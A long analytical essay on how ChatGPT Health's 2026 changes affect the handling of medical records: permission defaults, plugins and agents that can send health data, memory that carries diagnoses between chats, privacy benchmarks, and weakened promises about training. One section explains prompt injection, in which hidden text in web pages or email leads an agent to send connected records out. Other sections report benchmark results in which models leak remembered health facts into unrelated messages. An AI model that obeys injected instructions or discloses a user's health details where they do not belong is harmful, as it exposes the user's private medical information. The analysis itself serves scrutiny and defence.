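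So people probably asked most of their health questions outside the separate space, but those questions didn't necessarily need their records. ChatGPT doesn't need someone's chart to explain how vaccines work, and a person asking about a friend's rash is better off if ChatGPT doesn't look at theirs. A few testers may have stayed outside the space because they didn't want a question mixed up with their medical history. OpenAI hasn't published the share of outside conversations in which the records would have changed the answer, which is needed to tell how much harm the separation did.

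The second premise is obviously true for some questions. ChatGPT cannot tell a patient whether their LDL has risen since last year unless it has last year's figure. One early user, quoted in the announcement, described turning scattered diagnoses and surgery notes into a timeline they could explain to a physical therapist. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks, but that result doesn't show whether a connected record improves answers. Physicians tested Health with connected data before release, though OpenAI gives no results from those tests.

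Records can also make an answer worse. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. The patient will probably notice the mistake in a chat about that medication, but may never learn why ChatGPT ruled out grapefruit in a chat about a restaurant. The benefit of using records is therefore clearest in openly medical conversations, and harder to establish in the everyday ones that OpenAI used to justify opening the records to all chats.

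OpenAI could have taken a middle course and made connected data available in every chat, but only when the user typed @Health or picked it from a menu. Users would not have had to go to a separate space, which was the complaint that the 70% figure supports, and they would still have started each reading of their data themselves. The drawback is that a person with a shellfish allergy may forget to mention it, and ChatGPT would not have used the record to remind them unprompted. The July default was a fair compromise because ChatGPT could identify when the record might help but had to ask before using it. The September default dropped the requirement to ask for new users who don't change the setting.

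### How much control a permission gives

The third premise depends on what users think they are permitting. People usually connect a hospital for a particular purpose, such as making sense of a cholesterol test, but the permission applies to the plugin and isn't limited to that purpose. Suppose a woman connects her clinic to follow her blood results during a pregnancy, and weeks later asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager about travelling less. Because the pregnancy is relevant, ChatGPT may read about it under the default setting and build the letter around it, even though she had planned to tell no one at work for another month. She can delete any mention of it before sending the letter if she reads the draft carefully.

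Research on phones suggests that this gap between a general permission and a particular use is common. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a permission, then showed them examples. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests, although the phone treated them all as already approved. They objected more when an app used data out of sight. The situation is similar when ChatGPT silently reads a medical record during an unrelated chat, although someone who deliberately connected their record probably expects it to be used more than someone who installed a torch app expects their phone data to be used.

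People stop reading a permission prompt if they see it every time. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and 3% of those surveyed answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android then showed a long list of permissions before installation. The July prompt was better timed because it appeared during a relevant conversation. But a patient who asks ChatGPT about their results every day would soon tap "allow" from habit, and to that extent OpenAI lost less by dropping the prompt than it might seem.

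Neither finding supports the permissive default, however, because people tend to keep whatever default they're given. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. The share who agreed was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. A default can therefore lead people towards or away from what they would have chosen without one. On OpenAI's own figure, the permissive default may match what most Health users would choose. For the rest, "you can change this anytime" is true but will often have no effect.

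People also bring mistaken beliefs about chatbots to the decision. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health, some of whom believed that the law protected those conversations as it does disclosures to a licensed therapist. The sample is too small to show how widespread the belief is, but a person who holds it could read every word of a permission prompt and still misjudge it, because the mistake concerns what happens to the information afterwards.

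None of these researchers studied Health's own prompts. OpenAI is best placed to do so, and it could learn a lot by asking a sample of the 70% in which conversations they thought they had let ChatGPT use their records.

### When health information can leave ChatGPT

ChatGPT may be able to send email from a chat in which it has read a medical record. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare in July that users can combine health information with other apps in the same conversation, "subject to additional safeguards for sensitive actions". This lets ChatGPT fit physiotherapy exercises around a calendar, or turn three years of results into a message for a new doctor, but it also puts health data alongside tools that can contact other people. On Macs with Apple's own chips, for example, OpenAI has offered a plugin since August that can read and send text messages, and in October it added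 iCloud Mail.

OpenAI's main safeguard is a check on outgoing actions. Before ChatGPT acts in another plugin in a way that could disclose Health information, the check tests whether the sharing matches what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI lists emails, messages and the sharing of health information among the actions that can require review, and says ChatGPT may refuse some requests. The approval card names the app and describes the proposed action, so an attentive user can stop it.

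In the running-partner example, the check should work well. The user asks ChatGPT to send a training plan, which contains distances and rest days, so a line about the user's blood-pressure medication would go beyond the request. A request like "tell Sam why I'm missing training this week" is harder to check. The real reason may be a diagnosis, and sending it arguably matches the request, although the user might have been content with "I'm under the weather". In this case the confirmation prompt matters more than the automatic check, but OpenAI promises the prompt only for "some" sensitive actions.

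The user's settings for the other plugin also matter. A user might keep Health on a cautious setting but give their email plugin "Allow all actions", if the plugin offers it, so that ChatGPT can answer routine mail. OpenAI says a saved approval does not override its safety protections, so the Health check should still run. OpenAI does not say whether the user would always see a prompt before ChatGPT emailed a diagnosis.

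Less visible disclosures can happen without anyone sending a message. OpenAI explains that enabled apps can still receive context from conversations and memories. If someone has been discussing their cancer treatment and then asks Canva, a design service, for a flyer about a fundraising run, the treatment is arguably relevant context. Canva then handles whatever it receives under its own terms. OpenAI's current account of how Health works alongside other plugins doesn't mention January's extra security review for apps.

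Health information might also be disclosed through web searches, because OpenAI says in the same general guidance that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its search queries. For example, a search for whether a particular HIV drug interacts with an antacid would include the drug's name. OpenAI doesn't say whether Health is an exception. It describes the disclosure check as covering actions "in another connected plugin", and it's unclear whether a web search counts as one. The user may well want the search, but may not realise that ChatGPT took the drug's name from their record.

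### Health in an agent that keeps working

Health is also reaching dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. This makes these questions harder because a dot works while the user is doing something else. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams.

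A user might ask a dot to help them train for a half-marathon. The dot could follow their sleep and heart rate, move runs in the calendar and tell their running partner about each change. A bad night's sleep recorded on Tuesday might affect a message the dot sends on Thursday, and the user may see only the result, whereas in a chat they see every message before asking for the next. If the dot also works in the user's Slack, the same agent has their heart-rate data and can message their colleagues.

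OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections that include custom rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions. Custom rules could be especially useful for health data because users could in principle limit what the data is used for, which the permission levels don't let them do. For instance, a user could allow the dot to use sleep data only to plan runs. OpenAI doesn't report results for health data, so how reliably a dot would follow such a rule still needs to be tested.

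Since 28 October, OpenAI has been testing text messages between dots and Pro subscribers in the US. A dot can exchange texts only with its user, and it can text first when it has a relevant update. The texts travel through Linq, an outside messaging company. OpenAI says it and outside firms have tested Linq's system extensively for security weaknesses. If a dot texted about a new lab result, Linq would handle the message, and anyone near the user's phone might read it on the lock screen. OpenAI hasn't said whether dots send health updates this way, but a dot uses the same plugins and memory over text as it does in the app.

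### Instructions hidden in outside content

The risks so far arise when ChatGPT is trying to do what the user wants. Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping that an AI system will treat them as the user's own. Kobie, in *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's warning that hidden text in a web page could trick ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, into sharing private data from a connected account. The warning was about a possible attack and did not concern Health, but the same general danger applies to any system that can read private data, read strangers' content and send information out.

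The January design kept these abilities further apart. An ordinary chat could browse the web and read email but couldn't read a medical record, so an attacker who misled it couldn't take the record. Since July, one conversation can do all of this. With Health on "Always ask", a misled chat would still need the user's permission to read the record, and a user who had asked about flights might wonder why ChatGPT was asking for their lab results. Under the September default, ChatGPT can read the record without asking, so protection depends on the model recognising the trick or on OpenAI's checks blocking the information before it is sent out.

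OpenAI says its red-team exercises on those checks specifically target information connected in Health. That is the right thing to test, but the company hasn't published how many attacks it tried or how many succeeded. A user who wants more protection than the default can set Health to "Always ask" and avoid giving "Allow all actions" to any plugin that can send messages. The prompt will then be most useful when it appears unexpectedly.

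## Memory: how health facts pass from one conversation to another

A user's permission settings control when ChatGPT may read a connected record, but not what it remembers from the conversation. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to remember a diagnosis from a chat where the user let it read the record, then use the diagnosis weeks later in an unrelated chat without reopening the record.

### Notes, chat history and "dreaming"

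OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory has grown in stages, starting in April 2024 with saved memories, a list of short notes about the user. ChatGPT writes a note during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and keeps it until the user deletes it. These notes become outdated, so someone who mentioned a broken wrist in March might still get one-handed recipes in September, after it has healed.

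In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the notes, through a setting called "Reference chat history". A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming searched the user's chat history for details that might be useful later. In June 2026, OpenAI began releasing a much stronger version, first to paying users in the United States. It builds a picture of the user from many conversations and updates it over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In the same way, "has a biopsy next week" could become "had a biopsy in October".

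OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may add relevant details from past conversations to a new chat, much as it adds the user's custom instructions. The model therefore receives the remembered fact as text alongside the question and must determine whether to use it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that remembered details such as dietary preferences can also shape the wording of a web search, so memory can affect what leaves ChatGPT.

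OpenAI's tests show that the new system remembers more. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall in these tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. A third test measures whether memories stay up to date. As OpenAI describes them, none of the three tests measures whether ChatGPT leaves a fact out of a conversation where it doesn't belong.

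### From a synced diagnosis to a letter

In the January design, ChatGPT kept Health memories within Health, but it no longer does. If memory is on, a conversation that uses Health can create memories that any chat can use, although OpenAI says ChatGPT creates none directly from synced data.

1. The diagnosis syncs to ChatGPT as connected data. At this point it creates no memory.
2. He asks why he has been sleeping badly. ChatGPT reads the record, finds that he takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and suggests asking his doctor whether to take it in the morning. The conversation now contains the drug and the diagnosis, although he typed neither.
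3. ChatGPT remembers from this conversation that he is being treated for depression and has trouble sleeping.
4. Three weeks later, he asks for a letter to his landlord requesting an extra week to pay the rent. ChatGPT drafts one that begins by explaining that he has been struggling with depression.

The third step is partly a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT forms memories from facts that appear only in its own replies. But OpenAI's notice of 19 November refers to memories from "conversations" that use connected accounts, not just from the user's messages, and most people would go on to mention the drug themselves anyway.

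Under the January design, ChatGPT could not have used a memory of a Health conversation when drafting the letter in a main chat. Setting Health to "Always ask" would not restore that protection. ChatGPT would have to ask before reading the record in the second step, but by the fourth step it would no longer need the record. OpenAI does not describe a separate prompt for using a memory that came from a record.

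The promise about synced data still has some value, because ChatGPT does not turn twenty years of hospital visits into memories wholesale. An old prescription that never comes up in a chat should stay out of memory. But the user doesn't fully control what comes up, because under the September default ChatGPT can bring the record into a conversation unasked, and that conversation can then create a memory.

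OpenAI began feeding health conversations into ordinary memory within two months of releasing the stronger version of dreaming, which made that memory better at retaining details users hadn't asked it to keep.

### Contextual integrity

It seems obvious that something is wrong with the letter, but the distinction between "private" and "public" doesn't explain why, because the man's doctor and pharmacist already know about the depression, and he may have told his sister. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she published in a law journal in 2004, explains the problem better. It holds that the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply when it moves elsewhere, and that moving it in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy.

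*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) lists five things we need to specify to judge such a movement, or flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. For example, when a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence, the doctor may pass it to a specialist for treatment but not to the patient's employer. In the landlord example, the information and the person it is about stay the same.

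| Flow | Terms on which the information moves | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient to doctor | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Clinic to ChatGPT | At the patient's request, to help him understand his care | Yes, if he understood what he was connecting |
| Sleep conversation to memory | For any later chat in which ChatGPT finds it relevant | Doubtful, unless he expected this |
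| Memory to landlord, through the letter | Unasked, to support a request about rent | No |

The doubtful step is easy to miss because OpenAI already held the conversation, so no new person or company learns anything. But the transmission principle changes, which Taheri and colleagues describe as going from "ephemeral and scoped to persistent and global". The user mentioned his sleep to solve one problem, and ChatGPT kept that information for every later problem.

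If ChatGPT only drafts the letter, the man can delete the sentence about depression before sending it. He may not get the chance if ChatGPT can send the message itself. OpenAI doesn't say whether its check on outgoing Health information would detect a diagnosis that now comes from memory.

The January rule was also crude by the standard of contextual integrity. It kept a shellfish allergy out of restaurant suggestions, where using it would have fitted the norms, but allowed a depression diagnosis into a Health chat about a sore knee, where it might not belong. The July design can in principle handle both cases better, but only if the model judges each flow of information well, which the old rule did not require.

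People also disagree about the norms. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots. Six felt freer discussing their disability with an assistant than with people, because they thought of it as a helper that doesn't judge. Three thought mainly of the company holding the data and disclosed less than they would to someone they trusted. Seven liked that memory saved them from repeating themselves, and one was pleased when an assistant remembered their body weight in a discussion of medication doses. But after one participant told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them, every reminder to drink water came with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. The same person asked where to have dinner with a friend and was told that the suggestion didn't fit their diet.

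Twelve interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they suggest a reasonable test for using a remembered fact. Participants cared about whether the fact was relevant, and one also wanted the assistant to explain where it got the fact and why it was raising it. The sentence about depression in the landlord's letter arguably passes the relevance test, because illness can explain late rent. But the man may still have good reasons not to tell his landlord, so relevance alone, OpenAI's stated standard for using connected data, isn't enough.

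### What ChatGPT has remembered about real users

ChatGPT was saving health facts well before it could read medical records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories donated by 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, and 35% of the users had memories that contained health information. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. The help page of October 2026 no longer includes that assurance and instead warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT".

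In September, a much larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants, recruited through the crowdwork platform Clickworker, exported their whole ChatGPT history in February 2026 and donated it. Software removed names, places and phone numbers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then categorised the user's side of each conversation and scored its privacy risk from 1 to 5.

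The model detected personal health information in 21.31% of conversations. It rated 3.62% of all conversations as high or extreme risk, meaning they named a hospital, clinic or doctor, contained something like a patient number, or concerned a stigmatised condition such as HIV or addiction. The share of conversations at these risk levels was 5.5% in Brazil and between 3.2% and 3.4% in the other three countries. It was slightly higher for women (4.1%) than for men (3.4%).

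"One in five" sounds more alarming than most of the conversations behind it. About two-thirds of them scored only 2, the level for things like diet, exercise, or an age given for context. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures and stigmatised conditions 8%. (The counts differ slightly between parts of the paper, with 38,165 health conversations in one place and 37,828 in another, but this barely changes the percentage.)

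The instructions given to the rating model probably raised the figures. Zaman and Hoque told it to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. One of their examples of a stigmatised disclosure, with identifying details replaced, is a question about how long a flare-up usually lasts in someone newly diagnosed with HIV, which a nursing student or a worried brother could also ask. Removing names and places beforehand may have lowered the figures by hiding some of the hospitals and doctors the model was meant to identify.

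Two of the researchers checked 200 of the model's ratings and accepted 94%. This shows that the model mostly followed its instructions, including the one about whose symptoms they were, but not that 94% of the disclosures were really about the user. It is also easier to agree with a rating that comes with a written justification than to rate a conversation the same way from scratch.

Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 of the users. They searched the message just before each entry for a request to remember something, in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, allowing for typos. ChatGPT had made 95.36% of the entries without such a request, which closely matches what Dash and colleagues found in a different population.

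The paper describes this as saving without consent, which goes too far. Users could turn memory off, and a screenshot in the paper's appendix shows OpenAI's help page explaining that ChatGPT might save details without being asked. Still, few people read that page, and someone asking about a cough is unlikely to be thinking about it. The 95% figure is good evidence that people seldom chose what ChatGPT remembered.

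The paper's figure for health information in memory is less reliable because the rater's results contradict each other. The rater put 41.11% of entries in a health category but gave 81.69% of all entries a score of 1, which means the text has no personal health data. Going by the scores, about 18% of entries contained personal health information. Many of the rest probably recorded an age or occupation that had nothing to do with health.

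Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory selectively stores riskier facts and makes them permanent. Their examples show that this can happen. One entry, again with altered details, records that the user "undergoes outpatient medication-assisted treatment for opioid use disorder", and another records a cough and evening fever as a lasting description of the user. But the totals don't show that riskier facts are more likely to be stored. High and extreme risks made up 3.63% of memory entries, almost the same share as in conversations, while symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of health disclosures in memory than in chats. The stronger argument is that a fact in memory can influence any number of new chats, whereas a fact in an old chat matters mostly if someone opens that chat.

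The audit did not test ChatGPT Health. Its data covers ordinary ChatGPT up to February 2026, and the memory entries come from the older list of saved notes, not from dreaming. The participants also lived in countries where nobody could connect medical records. The audit therefore can't show how often a synced diagnosis ends up in memory today. It does show what ChatGPT tended to do with health facts in conversations, and a synced diagnosis now reaches memory by the same route.

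Repeating the audit on the new system would be difficult because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September, users' data exports no longer include memory entries.

### Testing whether models keep a fact in its place

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested the last step of the landlord example by giving models a set of memories and asking them to write to someone. They created ten fictional people with about 147 personal facts each, and paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, GPT-5 labelled facts as necessary or inappropriate to share, answering in turn as someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three views agreed, to leave out debatable cases.

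Some of the failures resemble the landlord's letter. In one, a model wrote a message to a university's financial aid office that mentioned that the user's doctor had raised the dose of his blood-pressure drug. Another message, to a bank's loan officer, included how much weight the applicant had lost.

The headline figures measure whether a fact ever leaks, not how often a model's messages leak it. For each fact that the model should sometimes withhold, the researchers ran every task where sharing it was inappropriate five times and counted a violation if the fact appeared even once. GPT-5 leaked 25% of such facts, and Qwen-3 32B, the worst model, leaked 69%. GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after a single task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times.

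Small risks add up in this way whenever someone uses an assistant often. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact in each message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* messages is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a diagnosis has a 1% chance of appearing in each drafted message, it has about a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40 messages. A user who checks the first few and finds nothing wrong has learned little about whether it will appear in later ones.

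When Mireshghallah and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to share only what was necessary, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15%, but also included the smallest share of necessary facts, 44%.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, found the same trade-off in answers addressed to the user. They tested 18 models on 200 questions where memories from another part of the user's life were irrelevant, and counted a failure if any of three answers used those memories inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53%, but this is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers had searched for questions likely to cause failures. The comparison between models is more useful. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 4%, but it also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of a separate set of cases, compared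 with 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 may have rarely used irrelevant memories partly because it used memory sparingly, and OpenAI has since worked to make ChatGPT use memory more.

To reduce leakage, Pulipaka and colleagues tried filtering memories before the model saw them, passing on only those whose wording was close enough to the question. The strictest filter cut average leakage from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A memory of a shellfish allergy shares little wording with a request for "somewhere nice for Friday", so a filter that keeps a user's depression out of a letter to a landlord may also keep the allergy out of a dinner plan.

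Training may work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to judge what suits each setting leaked under 5% of facts on the CIMemories test, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test to show that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it start bringing up sensitive memories where they don't belong. The effect therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI rewards in training, and its published memory tests reward recall.

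Memories that are harmless individually can also reveal a sensitive fact when combined. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and later comes across a directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme. Together, these details reveal who is going to counselling, where and when. In 288 such invented cases, a small open model working with six different memory systems stated the full secret 5.9% to 13.9% of the time, during tasks that didn't require it. ChatGPT's memory was not among the six, but dreaming also combines details from many conversations. If a user removes every memory containing the word "depression", the model might still be able to infer the depression from what remains.

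All of these experiments used invented people, and none used connected medical records or ChatGPT's own memory system. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are older than the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI was promoting when it launched Health in ChatGPT, so newer models may do better. The experiments show that a model can have access to a fact and still misjudge where it belongs. They don't measure how often ChatGPT makes this mistake with a diagnosis from a Health user's medical record.

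### What users can control

The main choice is which kind of chat to use for a health question. The table shows how memory works in each kind, based on OpenAI's help pages from autumn 2026.

| Kind of chat | Can it use existing memories? | Can it add to memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, memory on | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary chat, memory off | No | No, but ChatGPT may remember it if the user later turns memory on |
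| Temporary chat, personalised | Yes | No |
| Temporary chat, unpersonalised | No | No |
| Locked chat | Yes | Messages sent while it is locked do not personalise ordinary chats |
| Chat in a project with project-only memory | Only context from the same project | Only for that project |

For the man with the sleep problem, a personalised temporary chat would probably have been the best choice. It can use plugins, so ChatGPT should be able to read his record, but the chat creates no memory. He would have to avoid saving it afterwards, because saving turns it into an ordinary chat that memory can draw on. Locking the chat later would not remove what ChatGPT had already remembered.

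Turning memory off altogether is simpler, but users then lose the memories they like, such as a preferred writing style or their children's names. OpenAI says ChatGPT may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Users can also inspect what ChatGPT remembers, but the high-level memory summary may omit details, and the "Sources" shown under some answers may not include everything that shaped them. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can return to the older saved memories, which are easier to check because they appear as a list of separate items. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the original source in place. To remove the fact completely, users may have to delete it from a memory, a chat and a file.

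OpenAI does not describe a setting that keeps only health facts out of memory, though the January design came close. Zaman and Hoque recommend controls by category, and one of Taheri and colleagues' participants wanted to switch off a single subject, the warnings about disability benefits. A switch for each message would be less popular, since four of the eight participants who discussed that idea rejected it.

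OpenAI is more cautious with its business customers. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for medical organisations, the newer memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells organisations that turn it on not to enter protected patient information while using it. OpenAI says this is because its health-privacy agreement with those customers doesn't cover the feature. Consumers have no such agreement, and according to Zaman and Hoque, the newer memory had become their default by September.

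## What "not used for training" covers, and what it no longer covers

Memory carries a health fact between one person's chats, but training could carry it into a model that hundreds of millions of people use. In January and July, OpenAI promised not to train on Health users' conversations about their records. Since November, it has promised this only for data synced from a hospital or phone.

### How a chat becomes training data

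Training a model on text means adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at producing similar text. OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. The training material can include users' questions, ChatGPT's answers, images and files. A chat about a high LDL reading might serve as an example of how to explain a lab result or, if the user complained about the answer, of how not to.

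A model mostly learns general patterns from such examples, but it can also memorise passages, even rare ones. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text and recovered hundreds of passages word for word from its training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and began reproducing training data, and they collected more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

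Evidence on clinical text is more reassuring, though older. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a small Google model, on hospital notes to which they had added invented patient names. Their simple methods mostly failed to recover which patient had which condition. But BERT fills in missing words and doesn't write at length, so it is harder to extract text from than a chatbot.

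None of these experiments measured how likely a current ChatGPT model is to repeat a user's chat. The risk for any one conversation is probably very small, and a stranger who saw the output would still have to recognise the person. An LDL of 162 wouldn't be enough for that, but a rare genetic disease combined with a job as a small town's fire chief might identify someone even after software has removed the name. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets, and it said in January that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. Both measures should help, but some personal information may remain in the training data.

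### The three promises

In January, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on Health chats, files or memories. The promise applied only within the separate Health space, so it covered a question about a sore knee asked there with no records connected, but not the same question in a main chat. One answer on the help page said only that OpenAI did not train on personal health data "by default", which usually means that users can choose otherwise. OpenAI described no setting for this, and its other answers were unconditional, so this was probably loose wording.

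In July, OpenAI removed the space and attached the promise to the data instead. It said it would not train on connected medical records, Apple Health data, or any conversation that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". Other chats followed the setting. The promise was strong because users didn't have to do anything to benefit from it, but it was hard to tell whether it covered a particular chat. If a user had let ChatGPT read their medical record without asking first and then requested a list of restaurants, they couldn't tell from the list whether ChatGPT had consulted the record, and so whether OpenAI could train on that chat.

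Memory also left a gap in the July promise. In the example of the letter to the landlord, the promise covered the first conversation, about the man's sleep. But ChatGPT could mention his depression in the letter from memory alone, and OpenAI didn't say whether such a conversation counted as having "used" connected data. If it didn't count, OpenAI could have trained on the diagnosis in the letter, even in August.

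In its 19 November notice, OpenAI still excludes synced data from training, but only that data. Depending on the user's setting, it may now use conversations that refer to synced data, and content derived from it, to improve its models. OpenAI says the setting also controls memories, so they too have lost the protection they had in January.

The table shows whether OpenAI's wording at each stage allowed it to train on a given item.

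| Item | January design | From 23 July | From 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced lab result | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chat quoting that result | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on the setting |
| Health chat without connected data | Excluded inside Health; otherwise depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting |
| File uploaded by hand | Excluded inside Health; otherwise depends on the setting | Depends on the setting, unless the chat also used connected data | Depends on the setting |
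| Memory from a chat that used the result | Excluded | Not specified | Depends on the setting |

The November rule is easier to follow because the same setting now applies whether or not ChatGPT consulted the record, so users no longer have to work out whether it did. OpenAI made the rule uniform by lowering the protection for chats that drew on the record to the level of those that didn't.

### How the change reached users

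On 3 November, OpenAI's help page for Health still included the July promise in two separate answers. The new rule appears in the notice of 19 November, so OpenAI changed its policy between those dates, most likely on the 19th. By 30 November, OpenAI had added the new rule to the help page too, which makes a drafting error unlikely.

The change received little press coverage. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) came out two days before the revised notice and did not mention training. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, reported that OpenAI had updated the notice alongside the Android release, and that conversations referring to connected data follow the user's training setting. Faisal gave this half a sentence near the end of the article and didn't mention that OpenAI had promised the opposite four months earlier.

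OpenAI may have told users directly, but in the notice it says only that it "may" send an email or notification after a material change. A user who received no message could easily have missed the change. Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* had reported in July that OpenAI kept medical information out of training "regardless of your other settings", so anyone who remembered that had little reason to check again.

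OpenAI's failure to publicize the change is more serious because of what it told people in July. It said the setting made no difference to conversations that used their records, which gave them a reason to leave it alone. In November, the same setting began to determine whether OpenAI could use those conversations, and it was already on for anyone who had never changed it.

The notice also gives no start date for the conversations it covers. When someone discussed a biopsy report with ChatGPT in August, OpenAI's policy promised not to train on that chat, whatever their settings, and the November notice doesn't exempt it from the new rule. OpenAI may well apply the rule only to later conversations, but it hasn't said so. Whether it could lawfully apply the rule to earlier ones depends on consumer-protection law.

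### The model-improvement setting

The "Improve the model for everyone" control is under Settings, Data controls. It applies to personal accounts and is on unless the user turns it off. Users can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal by choosing "do not train on my content". A parent may manage the choice for a linked teenager.

OpenAI's business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI says it does not use content from ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces to improve its models unless the organisation chooses to share data. By default, then, OpenAI does not train on a patient's lab result that a doctor enters there, but it may train on a conversation the patient has with ChatGPT at home about the same result.

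The setting also covers the whole account, so users can no longer let OpenAI train on their recipes and travel plans but not their cholesterol data. Under the January and July designs, they could leave the setting on and rely on the separate promise about Health.

Opting out covers only new conversations. Suppose a woman connected her hospital in August, discussed her blood results on 25 November, turned the setting off on 1 December and asked another question the next day. OpenAI may use the November chat because it took place before she opted out. Her December question is excluded if she asked it in a new chat. If she added it to the November thread, it isn't clear that this counts as a "new conversation", so starting a new chat would be safer.

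A user who has opted out can still release a whole conversation by accident, because OpenAI may train on all of it if the user rates any answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For example, if ChatGPT explains a scan report, lists the patient's medications and gets one dose wrong, the patient might tap thumbs down to report the mistake. OpenAI may then use everything in the chat, including what ChatGPT quoted from the record. OpenAI's general guidance already contained this exception in August, when it seemed to conflict with the unconditional promise about Health. The November notice doesn't exclude Health chats from the exception. Someone who wants to point out an error without sharing the chat can correct ChatGPT in a message instead of rating the answer.

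Health information could also be used for training if a user includes it in a message to OpenAI's support team, because OpenAI may use support conversations to improve its services and models if the training setting is on. OpenAI asks Health users not to include medical information when they first contact support, and following that advice also helps keep the information out of training.

OpenAI does not train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, so a user who leaves the model-improvement setting on can ask about a connected lab result in a personalised temporary chat without contributing the conversation to training. If they save the chat, the setting applies to it. According to OpenAI, locking a chat leaves that setting unchanged, so locking alone does not keep the chat out of training.

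### Whether old Health chats keep the January promise

OpenAI hasn't said whether it still excludes the old chats and files in the Health Project from training. It says the project keeps "segmented controls", which might include that exclusion, but its only example concerns memories.

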